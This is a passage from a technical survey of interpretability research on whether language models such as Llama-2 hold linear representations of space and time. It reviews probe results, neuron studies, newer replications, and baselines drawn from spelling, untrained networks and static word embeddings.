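| Dataset | Number of names | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| United States places | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
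| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| News headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

The paper's well-known map and timelines show test names decoded from layer 50 of the 80 layers in the largest model.

For world places in the largest model, the probe's typical error is about 30 percent of the spread in the true coordinates. For places in New York City, it is 80 percent, so the probe does only a little better than placing every school and station at the average location. If the headlines are spread evenly over their eleven years, the typical error in dating them is about 1.6 years.

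In all six datasets, accuracy rises smoothly through roughly the first half of the layers and then levels off. Gurnee and Tegmark connect this to earlier research on factual recall, which found that language models retrieve information about a subject in their early and middle layers, usually at the last token of the subject's name.

Larger models scored higher on every dataset. The relative gain was largest for New York City, where the 70-billion-parameter model scored about 1.5 to 1.6 times as high as the smaller ones. Gurnee and Tegmark suggest that large enough models could eventually form detailed spatial models of individual cities. The New York scores only weakly support this, because *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that clues in the spelling of the names could account for those scores.

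Nonlinear probes with 256 hidden units did about as well as linear ones. Their largest gain in R² was 0.02, and for headlines in the smallest model they scored 0.467 against the linear probe's 0.564, probably because they overfitted. For Othello's disc colours, though, nonlinear probes did far better. Llama-2 seems to have linear representations of quantities close to latitude, longitude and date, or at least a linear probe can decode these three with little loss of accuracy.

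### The effect of the prompt

A model may need to answer any question about a place whose name it has just read, so training should favour a representation of the name that contains many facts. Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether the surrounding text affects the decoded coordinates by putting different prompts before the names and training probes on the resulting activations.

Asking the model for a place's latitude and longitude barely changed the accuracy of the decoded coordinates. Neither did saying that the place was in the United States or New York City, although this might have helped with ambiguous names such as City Hall. The coordinates can therefore be decoded at the name whether or not the prompt asks for them. But putting ten random tokens before the name reduced accuracy more than the researchers had expected. Capitalizing the whole name reduced it less, and the researchers think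 this is probably because capitals interfere with an early step in which the model combines the pieces of a name into one unit.

For headlines, the probes did noticeably better on the activation at an added full stop than on the activation at the last word. A full stop carries no information about the date, so the improvement suggests that the model gathers information about the whole sentence at that point. Gurnee and Tegmark describe the representations as "fairly robust" to prompting. That description is reasonable for prompts a person might write, but the results with random tokens show that the decoded position depends on more than the name.

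### One map for cities and lakes

A single probe could work even if the model stored several separate maps. If a model stored the latitudes of cities along one direction and those of lakes along another, a probe could add the two directions together and decode both. To check for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left one type of name, such as natural landmarks, out of the probes' training data and then tested the probes on that type.

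This test used the proximity error, the share of the probe's predictions for other names that land closer to the true position than its prediction for the right name. This measure adjusts for how crowded an area is, because an error of 500 kilometres matters much more on the American east coast than in Siberia. A perfect probe scores 0 and random guessing scores 0.5. The table shows the results for Llama-2-70B.

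| Dataset | Type included in training | Type held out |
|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.113 | 0.147 |
| United States places | 0.173 | 0.203 |
| New York City places | 0.266 | 0.322 |
| Historical figures | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.159 | 0.271 |
| News headlines | 0.144 | 0.219 |

When a type of world place is held out of training, the error rises only slightly, so most of the directions that locate one type of place also locate the others. Creative works are the main exception, but the probe still put works of the held-out type in roughly the right order, which suggests that it shifted their dates as a group. The types are also spread differently over the years, so a probe trained without one of them can easily learn the wrong average date. The researchers held out only types that made up a minority of a dataset, so they did not test whether a probe trained only on lakes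 and buildings could locate cities.

They also held out whole countries from the probe's training, because the probe might only be matching coordinates to the model's record of which country a place is in.

### Probes on a few principal components

Gurnee and Tegmark also trained probes with 100 to 1,000 times fewer weights, using principal components, to limit how much a probe could memorise. The first principal component of a set of activations is the direction along which they vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. Keeping the first k components reduces each activation to k numbers, and the coordinates play no part in choosing the components.

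As the researchers added components, these small probes put the names in the right order well before they predicted accurate values. The Spearman correlation, which compares only rankings, rose much faster than R². The two measures can differ widely. For example, if three people died in 1800, 1900 and 2000 and a probe outputs 1890, 1900 and 1910, the Spearman correlation is 1 because the ranking is perfect, but R² is only 0.19.

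Gurnee and Tegmark take the gap as further evidence that the model represents space and time explicitly. If a dozen or so components contain information about position, that information must account for much of the variation between names. They interpret the extra weights of a full probe as mainly converting the model's own coordinates into degrees and years. The probes needed more than two or three components partly because the first few mostly separated the different types of name.

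### Space neurons and time neurons

Every probe so far was trained on true coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark also looked for single neurons in Llama-2 that act like these probes. In each layer, the part that processes each token separately contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the residual stream, passes it through a nonlinear function and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. The neuron's input weights and its output vector can both be compared directly with a probe's direction.

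The researchers searched for neurons whose input or output weights had a high cosine similarity to the direction of a trained probe. They then projected the activations for all the names onto the weights of the best-matching neurons and plotted the results against true positions and dates. These neurons were sensitive to location or date across all the types of name in the datasets. One neuron in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. Rescaled, that neuron alone could account for 59% of the variance (0.77 squared), compared with 79% for a full probe on the same model.

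Gurnee and Tegmark treat a probe's score as an approximate upper limit on how well the model represents a quantity, because the probe is trained on the correct answers. They treat a single neuron's score as a lower limit, because the neuron's weights come only from learning to predict the next token. The neuron is also part of the model's own computation, so they call its existence "very strong evidence" that the model both learned and uses spatial and temporal features.

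The evidence that the model learned these features is better than the evidence that it uses them for location. The search started from a probe fitted to coordinates and covered about 350,000 neurons in the smallest model alone. A neuron that correlates with latitude may mainly respond to climate, language or continent. Selection can also make neurons look more specific than they are. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) picked neurons that responded to single concepts such as Paris. In one representative model, the gap between the neurons' responses to the concept and to other text fell from about 6 standard deviations to about 2 on examples not used to select them. Gurnee and Tegmark chose neurons by their weights rather than their scores, which should reduce this problem. They also tested use more directly by fixing the value of a time neuron, which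 changed the decade the model predicted for a work.

In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) found time-sensitive neurons without starting from a probe. They gave ten Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models the numbers from 1525 to 2524, once labelled as years and once as plain numbers, and selected the neurons that were consistently more active for years. These neurons made up 0.67 to 1.71 percent of the total and were mostly in the middle and late layers. In the larger models, the average activity of the 1,000 most selective neurons was lowest near the present and rose roughly with the logarithm of the distance in years, so it changed about as much between 10 and 20 years ago as between 100 and 200. In the best layer of the 72-billion-weight Qwen model, this logarithmic curve accounted for 76 percent of the variance for past years.

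A linear timeline probe assumes that a year has the same length everywhere on the axis. These results suggest that some neurons compress distant years, but they cover only years written as numbers, not the names of people or songs. Li, Yao and colleagues fixed the present at 2025 for their curves. When they instead estimated the present from the models' judgements of how similar two years are, the clearest estimates ranged from 2010 to 2024.

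### A mesh of reference points, or a set of waves

Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that the model represents places using a "discretized hierarchical mesh" rather than latitude and longitude. The model would have directions for a limited number of reference points and represent each place as a weighted mixture of the nearest ones. It would use several scales, perhaps with widely spaced points for continents and closer ones for regions or neighbourhoods.

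A linear probe would work well on such a mesh. Suppose the mesh has reference points at latitudes 30 and 60, each with its own direction, and the model represents a place at latitude 40 as two-thirds of the first direction plus one-third of the second. A probe that gives 30 for the first direction and 60 for the second would output 20 + 20 = 40. The researchers expect larger models to have more reference points and finer scales, but they did not extract a mesh from Llama-2.

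Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derive a different account mathematically in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They start from how often words occur near each other in text. Years that are close together tend to appear in the same passages, and so do neighbouring states. Their main assumption is that, after adjusting for how common each word is, how often two such words occur together depends only on how far apart the years or places are. The gap between 1850 and 1860 therefore counts the same as the gap between 1950 and 1960.

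Under this assumption, they proved that the principal components of simple word embeddings are waves. For a concept that repeats, such as the months, let x be the position in the cycle, running from −1 to 1. The components come in pairs

aₙ cos(πnx) and aₙ sin(πnx), where aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

if co-occurrence falls off exponentially and σ measures how slowly it does so. With many words and σ = 1, the first three sizes are about 0.43, 0.22 and 0.15. The slowest wave is the largest, and plotting the first pair gives a circle of months. Years do not repeat, so their waves have slightly different lengths and trace an open curve.

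A probe can approximate a straight scale by adding waves in the right proportions. Between −1 and 1, the sum (2/π)(sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …) approaches x. For a year at x = 0.5, it gives 0.64 with one wave, 0.42 with three and 0.55 with five. Karkada and colleagues show that the squared error of the best linear probe falls in proportion to r^(−1/D), where r is the number of components and D is 1 for a timeline and 2 for a map. Halving the squared error therefore takes twice as many components on a timeline and four times as many on a map. This may also explain why Gurnee and Tegmark's small probes recovered order before exact values. One slow wave rises over most of a timeline, which is enough to put most dates in order, but accurate dates also require the faster waves.

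The predicted shapes matched both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal activations of language models for months, years and the 48 contiguous US states. Embeddings of moderate size still arranged the months in a circle even after the researchers removed all co-occurrences between months from the data. Other words supply the missing information. For example, "ski" appears more often with December than with August.

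A model could represent places with a mesh of evenly spaced reference points and still have waves as its principal components, because the similarity between two places would still depend mainly on their distance. Karkada and colleagues explain how the waves could arise from pairwise word statistics alone. Such statistics do contain part of the map. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reports R² values of 0.50 to 0.59 for static word embeddings on the same world places, well below the Llama-2 scores.

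Gurnee and Tegmark suggested looking for the mesh with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns many directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows why the result would be hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder can represent a continuous quantity with a small group of features that together cover the whole range, or with many features that each cover a short stretch. The paper reports that, in practice, sparse autoencoders use an inefficient mixture of the two. Features for particular regions would therefore look like a mesh even if the model's representation were a smooth surface that the autoencoder had cut into pieces.

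One version of Gurnee and Tegmark's abstract says that the models learn "literal world models", but the paper itself calls a model of space and time "a necessary ingredient within a larger world model". Gurnee and Tegmark "conjecture, but do not show" that the representations they found underlie a fuller causal model that the network uses for inference and prediction. Such a model could represent what an eruption of Vesuvius would do to Naples, while a map can show that the two are close without representing that effect.

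### Replications on newer models

Llama-2 dates from 2023, and current models are far more capable. Wu and colleagues repeated the world-map experiment on 17 newer models from five families (Qwen, Llama, Phi, Mistral and Gemma), ranging from 0.6 billion to 72 billion weights. They gave each model phrases such as "The city of Paris" and trained ridge probes to predict the city's latitude and longitude from the activation at the last token. On held-out cities, R² was between 0.43 and 0.68 in every model, and close to zero when they shuffled the coordinates among the cities.

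These scores are much lower than 0.88 to 0.91, but the experiments are not comparable. Wu and colleagues used only 45 cities, so each probe was trained on about 36 examples, compared with tens of thousands of names in the original study. Their result shows that some linear geographic information is common across model families, but it is weak evidence about whether maps improve with model size. The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.53 for latitude and 0.67 for longitude, and the 72-billion-parameter one scored 0.58 and 0.45, but with so few cities these differences could easily be noise.

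It remains doubtful whether language models have city-scale maps. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three recent models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, by giving them coordinates in Los Angeles and London and asking them to describe the locations. The answers were compared with the location descriptions in Airbnb listings. Two of the models scored worse than a baseline that picked descriptions at random from the training listings, and Gemma scored only slightly better than the baseline.

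This test is stricter than a probe. The random baseline used real listings, which gave it an advantage because they share a style and vocabulary with the correct answers. A model could also represent where a named street is and still fail to describe a spot from its coordinates. But if these models had formed detailed city maps that they could readily use, they would probably have done better.

After further training on the listings, the models did much better at locations they had seen. Their performance in parts of the city left out of training depended on how Chu and colleagues supplied the location. Coordinates written as text were best for recalling known places, while a continuous code that gives nearby points similar vectors was better for new areas. Probes and clustering also suggested that the models were organised more spatially inside with the continuous code, but that code already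 encoded which points were close together.

### Order in time and space from a few examples

In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) used embedding models, which companies offer online. These models turn a text into a single vector, usually so that texts with related meanings get similar vectors. The researchers did not use a model's internal activations or a probe trained on coordinates, both of which the original map and its replications require.

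Their method needs only a few seed pairs from opposite ends of the scale, such as an early and a late speech. Let pₖ be the vector of the later text in pair k and qₖ the vector of the earlier one. The time axis is the sum of the differences,

d = Σ (pₖ − qₖ)

and the score of any other text c is the cosine similarity between c and d. If one pair has the vectors (3, 1) and (1, 1), then d is (2, 0), because whatever the two texts share cancels out. A text at (2, 2) scores 0.71 and a text at (1, 2) scores 0.45, so the method ranks the first as later. It produces an order and not a date.

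Feuerstein and colleagues first ranked US State of the Union speeches from 1988 to 2019. They measured success with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the correct order minus the share in the wrong order. With three seed pairs, a Voyage AI model reached 0.79, so it ordered about 90 percent of pairs correctly. OpenAI's ada-002 reached 0.59. The scores were unstable with a single seed pair.

For famous places, a Google embedding model with two seed pairs per axis gave a τ of 0.62 for latitude and 0.80 for longitude. The researchers then stretched the scores to fit the true range of coordinates and drew a world map. Stonehenge and Machu Picchu appeared close to their real positions, but the Statue of Liberty was far from New York. The researchers suggest that this error may come from the statue's many replicas or from the ordinary words "statue" and "liberty" in its name.

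The experimenter seeds the two axes with at most eight places whose positions are known, which gives far less influence over the layout than fitting thousands of coordinates does. Most of the order must therefore come from the embeddings, and in this respect the crude map is better evidence than a more accurate one. However, the stretching fixes the edges of the map. Embedding models have also usually had extra training on the similarity of texts, so the result doesn't carry over directly to the inside of a next-token predictor.

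The time axis was also local. The researchers averaged the embeddings of each day's world news from May 2020 to October 2025 and could order days that fell between their seeds, but the order broke down when they extended an axis to earlier or later days. They conclude that the axis follows changes in what the news is about rather than a universal representation of time. Topics, jargon and grammar change over the years, and a method that ranks texts by similarity to old and new examples will pick up those changes. Some order remained after they masked years, events and people's names, but they call these results preliminary.

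### Positions of objects in a described scene

Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, studied whether a model represents positions given only in the prompt, such as where a cup is in a story, rather than lasting facts such as the location of a city. They define a spatial world model as a set of objects with positions in three-dimensional space, which leaves out movement and time. They gave the 3-billion-weight version of Llama-3.2 short descriptions built from 61 objects and six relations, for example that a cup is above a table and a book is to the left of the cup.

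Linear probes recovered the relations almost perfectly. But the word "above" is in the prompt and a probe may simply detect it, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers therefore examined how the model arranges the relations. If the model has something like a space, the direction for "above and right" should be close to the sum of the directions for "above" and "right".

The match was poor in the full activations, where the average cosine similarity for four such combinations was 0.40, an angle of about 67 degrees. After the researchers projected everything onto a few principal components, the average rose to 0.99. Some increase was to be expected, because directions line up more easily in two or three dimensions than in thousands, and the researchers had derived these dimensions from the relations themselves. Still, all four combinations would rarely match this closely by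 chance, so the model seems to contain a small subspace in which the relations add up sensibly. That subspace accounts for only part of the difference between one description and another.

Tehenan and colleagues then added one of the six directions to the activations and asked the model where the object was. The answer matched the added direction in 446 of 600 cases (74.3 percent). "Above", "below" and "left" worked every time, while "right" worked in 79 percent of cases, "in front of" in 62 percent and "behind" in only 5 percent. The researchers suggest that "in front of" is harder to steer because it consists of several tokens, but this does not explain why "behind" did much worse.

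They conclude that the model uses the subspace when it generates text. The experiment shows that the directions affect the answer, but it doesn't show that they move an object in an internal scene, because adding a direction for "above" could just make the word "above" more likely. A better test would ask the model about a consequence of the new position, such as whether the cup is now higher than a third object.

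Even if models do represent positions in this way, they may not use one spatial system for all purposes. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find spatial features in models doing different kinds of spatial task, including tasks about relations between objects and about compass directions. Only 12 to 18 percent of the features overlapped between kinds of task. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes transferred well between cities and lakes, but both are geographic locations. The low overlap suggests that a model could locate Naples with one set of features and a cup on a table with a largely different set.

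## Boards and maps recovered without the trained model

A probe's score on a trained network may reflect a board the network computed or a map it stored. The probe also learns from its labels, and the move list or the spelling of a name can reveal part of the answer. To measure how much of a decoded board or map depends on training, researchers remove what the network learned and decode again.

### Control tasks

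If activations still identify the input, a powerful enough probe can learn almost any task from them, whether or not the network has learned it. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model, to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed, random part of speech, so "dog" might count as an adverb in every sentence. ELMo cannot have learned these labels, so a probe can only get them right by recognising the word from its activation and memorising the label.

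Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, small hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

With 1,000 hidden units, the nonlinear probe beat the linear one by 0.1 points on the real labels and by more than 20 on the random ones. The nonlinear probe's slightly higher score on the real labels is therefore poor evidence that ELMo contains anything a linear probe misses. Shrinking the hidden layer removed much of the probe's capacity to memorise and barely reduced its accuracy. Hewitt and Liang compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials, whereas Alain and Bengio had compared them to thermometers.

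In names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the nonlinear probe also often mislabelled "Systems" as a plural proper noun, which the linear probe did much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that ELMo marks proper nouns and plural endings separately and that the nonlinear probe combined the two. A nonlinear probe on Othello-GPT can similarly get a disc's colour by combining the disc's owner with the player about to move. The answer is right in that case, but the probe does the last step, not the network.

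Pimentel and colleagues object in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that the random labels in control tasks remove the ambiguity of language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but always has the same label in a control task, so the best possible solver just memorises each word's label and guesses the most common label for unfamiliar words. Voita and Titov propose in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) counting how many bits it takes to describe the labels with a probe's help, which also penalises complicated probes. They report that this method gives sensible results without the tuning that Hewitt and Liang recommend.

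The objection matters for boards and maps because simple memorisation is not the main worry there. A disc's colour depends on the whole sequence of moves, and every name in a map's test set is new to the probe. A probe could not predict random labels for whole names, which fits the near-zero scores Wu and colleagues got after shuffling coordinates among cities. But new names share words and spellings with old ones, and every new game consists of the same 60 moves. A probe can use these regularities, so researchers need baselines that contain them.

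### Untrained networks

Li and colleagues also fitted probes to an untrained Othello-GPT with random weights. Linear probes got 26.7 percent of squares wrong after the first layer and 28.9 percent after the last. Nonlinear probes got between 25.4 and 26.4 percent wrong. On the network trained on synthetic games, the best linear probe got 20.4 percent wrong and the best nonlinear probe got 1.7 percent wrong.

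Probes on the untrained network do much better than a decoder that labels every square "empty", which is wrong on about 53 percent of squares. Li and colleagues point out that even a random network preserves some information about the moves. An untrained network has a random vector for each of the 60 moves, and its attention should mix the vectors of all the moves so far in roughly equal amounts. Sixty random vectors in 512 dimensions are almost certain to be linearly independent, so a linear probe can detect whether a given move is in the mixture. The mixture contains little information about who played the move or which discs flipped afterwards. The probes therefore scored about as well as a decoder that correctly identifies which squares are full but guesses every colour.

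By this comparison, training improved the linear probe's accuracy by only about six percentage points, but a small gain can be misleading. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for parts of speech were 96.6 percent accurate on ELMo's second layer and 96.3 percent accurate on an untrained version, yet selectivity was 31.4 on the trained layer and 20.6 on the untrained one. The untrained network makes it easy to identify the word, and the probe can use that as a shortcut. The trained layer makes this harder, so the probe must rely more on something ELMo learned. The small gain in Othello-GPT was also misleading, because the probe was predicting each square's colour, and a linear probe can recover the board almost perfectly when the squares are labelled "mine" and "yours" instead.

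Even the layout of the board can be partly recovered from an untrained network. Li and colleagues plotted the probes' weights with one dot per square, and the plot for the untrained network showed what they describe as a "somewhat jumbled version" of the board's grid.

The untrained network has no information about which squares are adjacent, so this partial grid must come from the games and from fitting the probes. Play spreads outwards from the centre and each move has to touch existing discs, so neighbouring squares tend to fill at related times. Probes for adjacent squares will therefore put similar weights on many of the same moves. Li and colleagues suggest that correlations between neighbouring squares may also explain the clearer grid in the trained networks. Lee and colleagues' later test on made-up activations partly supports this, because game statistics alone produced a weaker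 version of the layout they found in Othello-GPT.

Nanda and colleagues' probes of an untrained network were only 33.9 to 37 percent accurate, while the linear error rates of Li and colleagues correspond to 71 to 73 percent. The two results are not directly comparable, because Nanda and colleagues' table combines colour and owner labels, and they trained their probes with a different procedure and different data. Their accuracy is also lower than the roughly 46 percent that a decoder gets on random games by always answering "empty", so it can hardly be the best that a probe could do with an untrained network. A more useful baseline in the same table picks, for each square and move number, the label that was most common in 60,000 games. It was right 61.8 percent of the time without any network or move list.

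### A board that ignores flips

These baselines vary a lot, and a score has to be judged against a suitable one. Pranjal Garg's *How High Is 0.6?* proposes a general scale that runs from the floor to a ceiling, the best score possible from the full input. The researcher sets the floor by choosing a simple description of the input that suits the question. The normalised score is

U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

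so U is 0 for a probe that only matches the floor and 1 for a probe that recovers everything above it. A probe below the floor has a negative U.

Garg first tested the scale on small transformers that learned to combine the results of several noisy studies, a task in which both reference points, the floor and the ceiling, can be calculated exactly. When the studies became noisier, a probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. U went from 0.78 to 0.82, so the network was still recovering about the same share of what the data allowed. A lower raw score can therefore reflect the test data rather than the network.

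The ceiling for Othello is exactly 1 because the moves determine the board. Garg built three floors, each with more information about the moves than the last, without simulating any flips. The table shows how well decoders did on random games with colour labels. Owner labels gave nearly identical figures.

| Information available to the decoder | Accuracy, all squares | Accuracy, full squares |
|---|---|---|
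| The square and the move number | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| Also whether the square was among the last four moves, who played it, and its distance from the last move | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Also whether anyone has ever played the square, who, and how long ago | 0.80 | 0.64 |

The first row agrees with the 61.8 percent that Nanda and colleagues got from square and move number. The last row is essentially the board as it would look if discs never changed colour. It identifies all the empty squares, about 46 percent of the total, and gets 64 percent of the rest right, so its accuracy is 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.64, or about 0.80.

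A board without flips does so well partly because flips can cancel out. In the opening C5, C6, for example, the first move flips the disc on D5 to black and the second flips it back to white, so the board without flips matches the real board on that square.

Garg then trained new probes on the released Othello-GPT. The linear probe for colour had an accuracy of 0.745, below the floor of 0.80, so its U is negative (−0.30). The linear probe for owner labels had an accuracy of 0.986 against a floor of 0.81, so its U is (0.986 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81), or about 0.93 (0.92 from Garg's unrounded figures). Both probes used the same activations and had nearly the same floor, but only the owner probe recovered the effect of the flips.

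Garg also used conditional probing, which tests whether a probe given both the simple description and the activations is more accurate than one given the description alone. For colour, adding the activations changed a linear probe's accuracy from 0.768 to 0.767. For owner, accuracy rose from 0.808 to 0.989. This is a fairer test than comparing separate probes, because a network might discard easy information and still compute something new.

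Some of the exact values depend on the probes. Garg's nonlinear probe for colour was only 0.89 accurate, for a U of 0.45, but Garg trained it on far less data than Li and colleagues used. Their best nonlinear probe was about 0.98 accurate, which would give a U of about 0.9 against the same floor. Their best linear probe, at just under 0.80, would match the floor rather than fall below it. Even so, the linear colour board contains at most what anyone could write down from the move list without knowing how discs flip. The result for owner labels could shrink somewhat, because Garg did not try decoders that approximate flips with rules of thumb, and these would raise the floor.

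### Maps from the spelling of names

For places and dates, Garg used the spelling of the name as the simple description. The decoder gets counts of all two- to four-character sequences in the name, so "Paris" becomes Pa, ar, ri, is, Par, ari, ris, Pari and aris. It starts with no geographic information and learns from the same training names as the original probes. It can learn, for example, that names containing "shire" tend to be in England, or that a name starting with "Iowa's" refers to a county in the Midwest.

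No one can calculate the ceiling, because it depends on how much a perfectly informed reader could infer from a name. Garg set it to 1, which can only make a positive U too low. The floor may be too low, because a better decoder might infer more from the spelling, and that would make U too high. The values below, for Gurnee and Tegmark's published probes on Llama-2, are therefore approximate.

| Dataset | Spelling floor (R²) | Llama-2-7B (R²) | Llama-2-70B (R²) | U, 7B | U, 70B |
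|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| United States places | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −0.17 | 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

Spelling alone gives an R² of 0.61 for world places, about two-thirds of the 0.91 reached with the largest model. The model accounts for 77% of the variance that spelling leaves unexplained ((0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) = 0.77). The probe therefore could not have learned much of the world map from the letters of the names.

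The New York City map does not pass this test. Its floor has a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.37, which includes the largest model's score, and the smallest model scores below that range. Names in this dataset often contain a borough or a number. Llama-2 might still represent the city's layout, since a probe on one activation has no direct access to a name's full spelling and can fall short of the floor for that reason. But neither the published scores nor their improvement with model size is evidence that it does. As Garg notes, larger models may make better use of the clues in the names.

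Llama-2-7B has an R² of 0.79 both for the deaths of historical figures and for the release dates of creative works such as songs and films, but the score is much better evidence of a timeline for the creative works, because spelling explains much of the first score and little of the second. Spelling probably helps date historical figures because names go in and out of fashion and differ between cultures that were prominent in different eras. Garg suggests that it helps less with creative works because Gurnee and Tegmark kept all of one creator's works on the same side of the train-test split, so spellings learned from one artist's titles don't help with another's.

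### Maps from word vectors

A static word embedding contains much more information about a name than its spelling does, because it records which words the name tends to appear near, but it involves no processing of the name in context. Researchers had found geography in such records long before Llama-2. *World Properties without World Models* recounts that Louwerse and Zwaan recovered the relative locations of cities in 2009 using latent semantic analysis, which compresses a table of word counts across many documents into a short vector for each word. Later studies used regression to predict the coordinates, populations and economic output of cities and countries from Word2Vec, a set of static embeddings trained on news.

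Feuerstein and colleagues describe another early approach, multidimensional scaling, which arranges items so that the distances between them match their dissimilarities. If three cities have dissimilarities of 3, 4 and 5, only one triangle fits, apart from rotations and mirror images. Because the method arranges the cities without using their true coordinates, the experimenter supplies much less of the picture than with a probe.

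The closest forerunner of the Llama-2 map is *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021), which tested whether language models arrange the names of cities and countries as they are arranged in the real world. It found only limited geographic information, with the most in the larger models, and suggested that models could learn it from indirect patterns of co-occurrence. According to Elan Barenholtz's *World Properties without World Models*, the language models in that study (BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2) predicted coordinates no better than Word2Vec did. Gurnee and Tegmark criticised the 2021 study for using small models and only a few hundred cities, but did not try static embeddings such as Word2Vec on their own data.

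Barenholtz ran that comparison on Gurnee and Tegmark's world places and historical figures, using their split into training and test names. Barenholtz represented each name by the average of its word vectors and then fitted the same kind of ridge regression. Three standard sets of embeddings gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. Llama-2 scored 0.88 to 0.91 for coordinates and 0.79 to 0.84 for year of death, so about half of the variance can be predicted without a language model, and the language models add a lot to that.

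The spelling floors, 0.61 and 0.60, are slightly higher than all of these scores. The comparison is loose because Barenholtz left out names that contained no known words. But the spelling decoder starts with no information about how people use the names, so a score of 0.5 from word vectors doesn't have to reflect much knowledge of geography.

Barenholtz searched the word vectors for words whose similarity to a place name rises or falls with the place's longitude or latitude. Eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and western ones to words for American universities, such as "ucla" and "purdue". Southern places were closer to "madagascar" and "dengue". Similarity to a single word had a correlation of up to 0.45 with a coordinate. A regression can combine many of these similarities into a rough map, although none of the words gives a place's location.

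Averaging cannot tell apart two places with the same name. Barenholtz therefore also used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate static vector for each Wikipedia article. Wikipedia2Vec trains each article's vector to predict both the articles linked with that article and the words around links to it. The table covers only test names with such a vector.

| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error | R², year of death | Median error |
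|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The article vectors score as high as the smaller language model Pythia-2.8B on coordinates and about as high as Llama-2-7B on year of death. The second and third rows use the same text and training method, so the gain between them comes mostly from having one vector for each place or person.

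The article vectors and Pythia have almost the same R², but Pythia's median error is half as large. R² squares each error, so a few places put on the wrong continent can offset many accurate placements. Pythia evidently places most names fairly well and some very badly, while the article vectors give a blurrier map with fewer extreme misses. Llama-2-7B is better on both measures, with a median error less than a third of Pythia's or the article vectors'. The claim that static vectors match a language model on coordinates therefore holds only for Pythia's R².

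The main objection to this comparison is that the article vectors get help that the language model does not. Barenholtz looked up the right article for each name, whereas Llama-2 must identify the place or person from the name alone. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, the source of the datasets. They benefit from links between articles too, since an article about a town often links to neighbouring towns and to its region. Barenholtz accepts the first two points and calls the article vectors "an existence proof" rather than an equal competitor. They show that fixed associations can support most of the probe's performance once somebody has identified the place, but not that Llama-2 works the same way.

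Barenholtz tested for a more direct connection by removing from the activations everything linearly predictable from the averaged word vectors. This removed at most a third of the variance in the activations, but for Llama-2-7B it reduced the R² for coordinates from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39, and the R² for year of death from 0.78 to about 0.3. Removing the same amount of variance in random directions, or using word vectors that belonged to the wrong names, made almost no difference. Most of what the probe decodes from Llama-2 is therefore linearly related to information in static embeddings, even though the embeddings themselves yield a much worse map.

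Llama-2's advantage may come from assembling names from several tokens, while a probe on the input uses only the last one. When Barenholtz averaged the model's input vectors over all the tokens of each name, R² was 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, about the same as for static embeddings. Most of the improvement therefore happens in the layers that process the name. According to Barenholtz, the improvement consists largely of sorting places into the right country and people into the right century.

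### Why word counts contain a map

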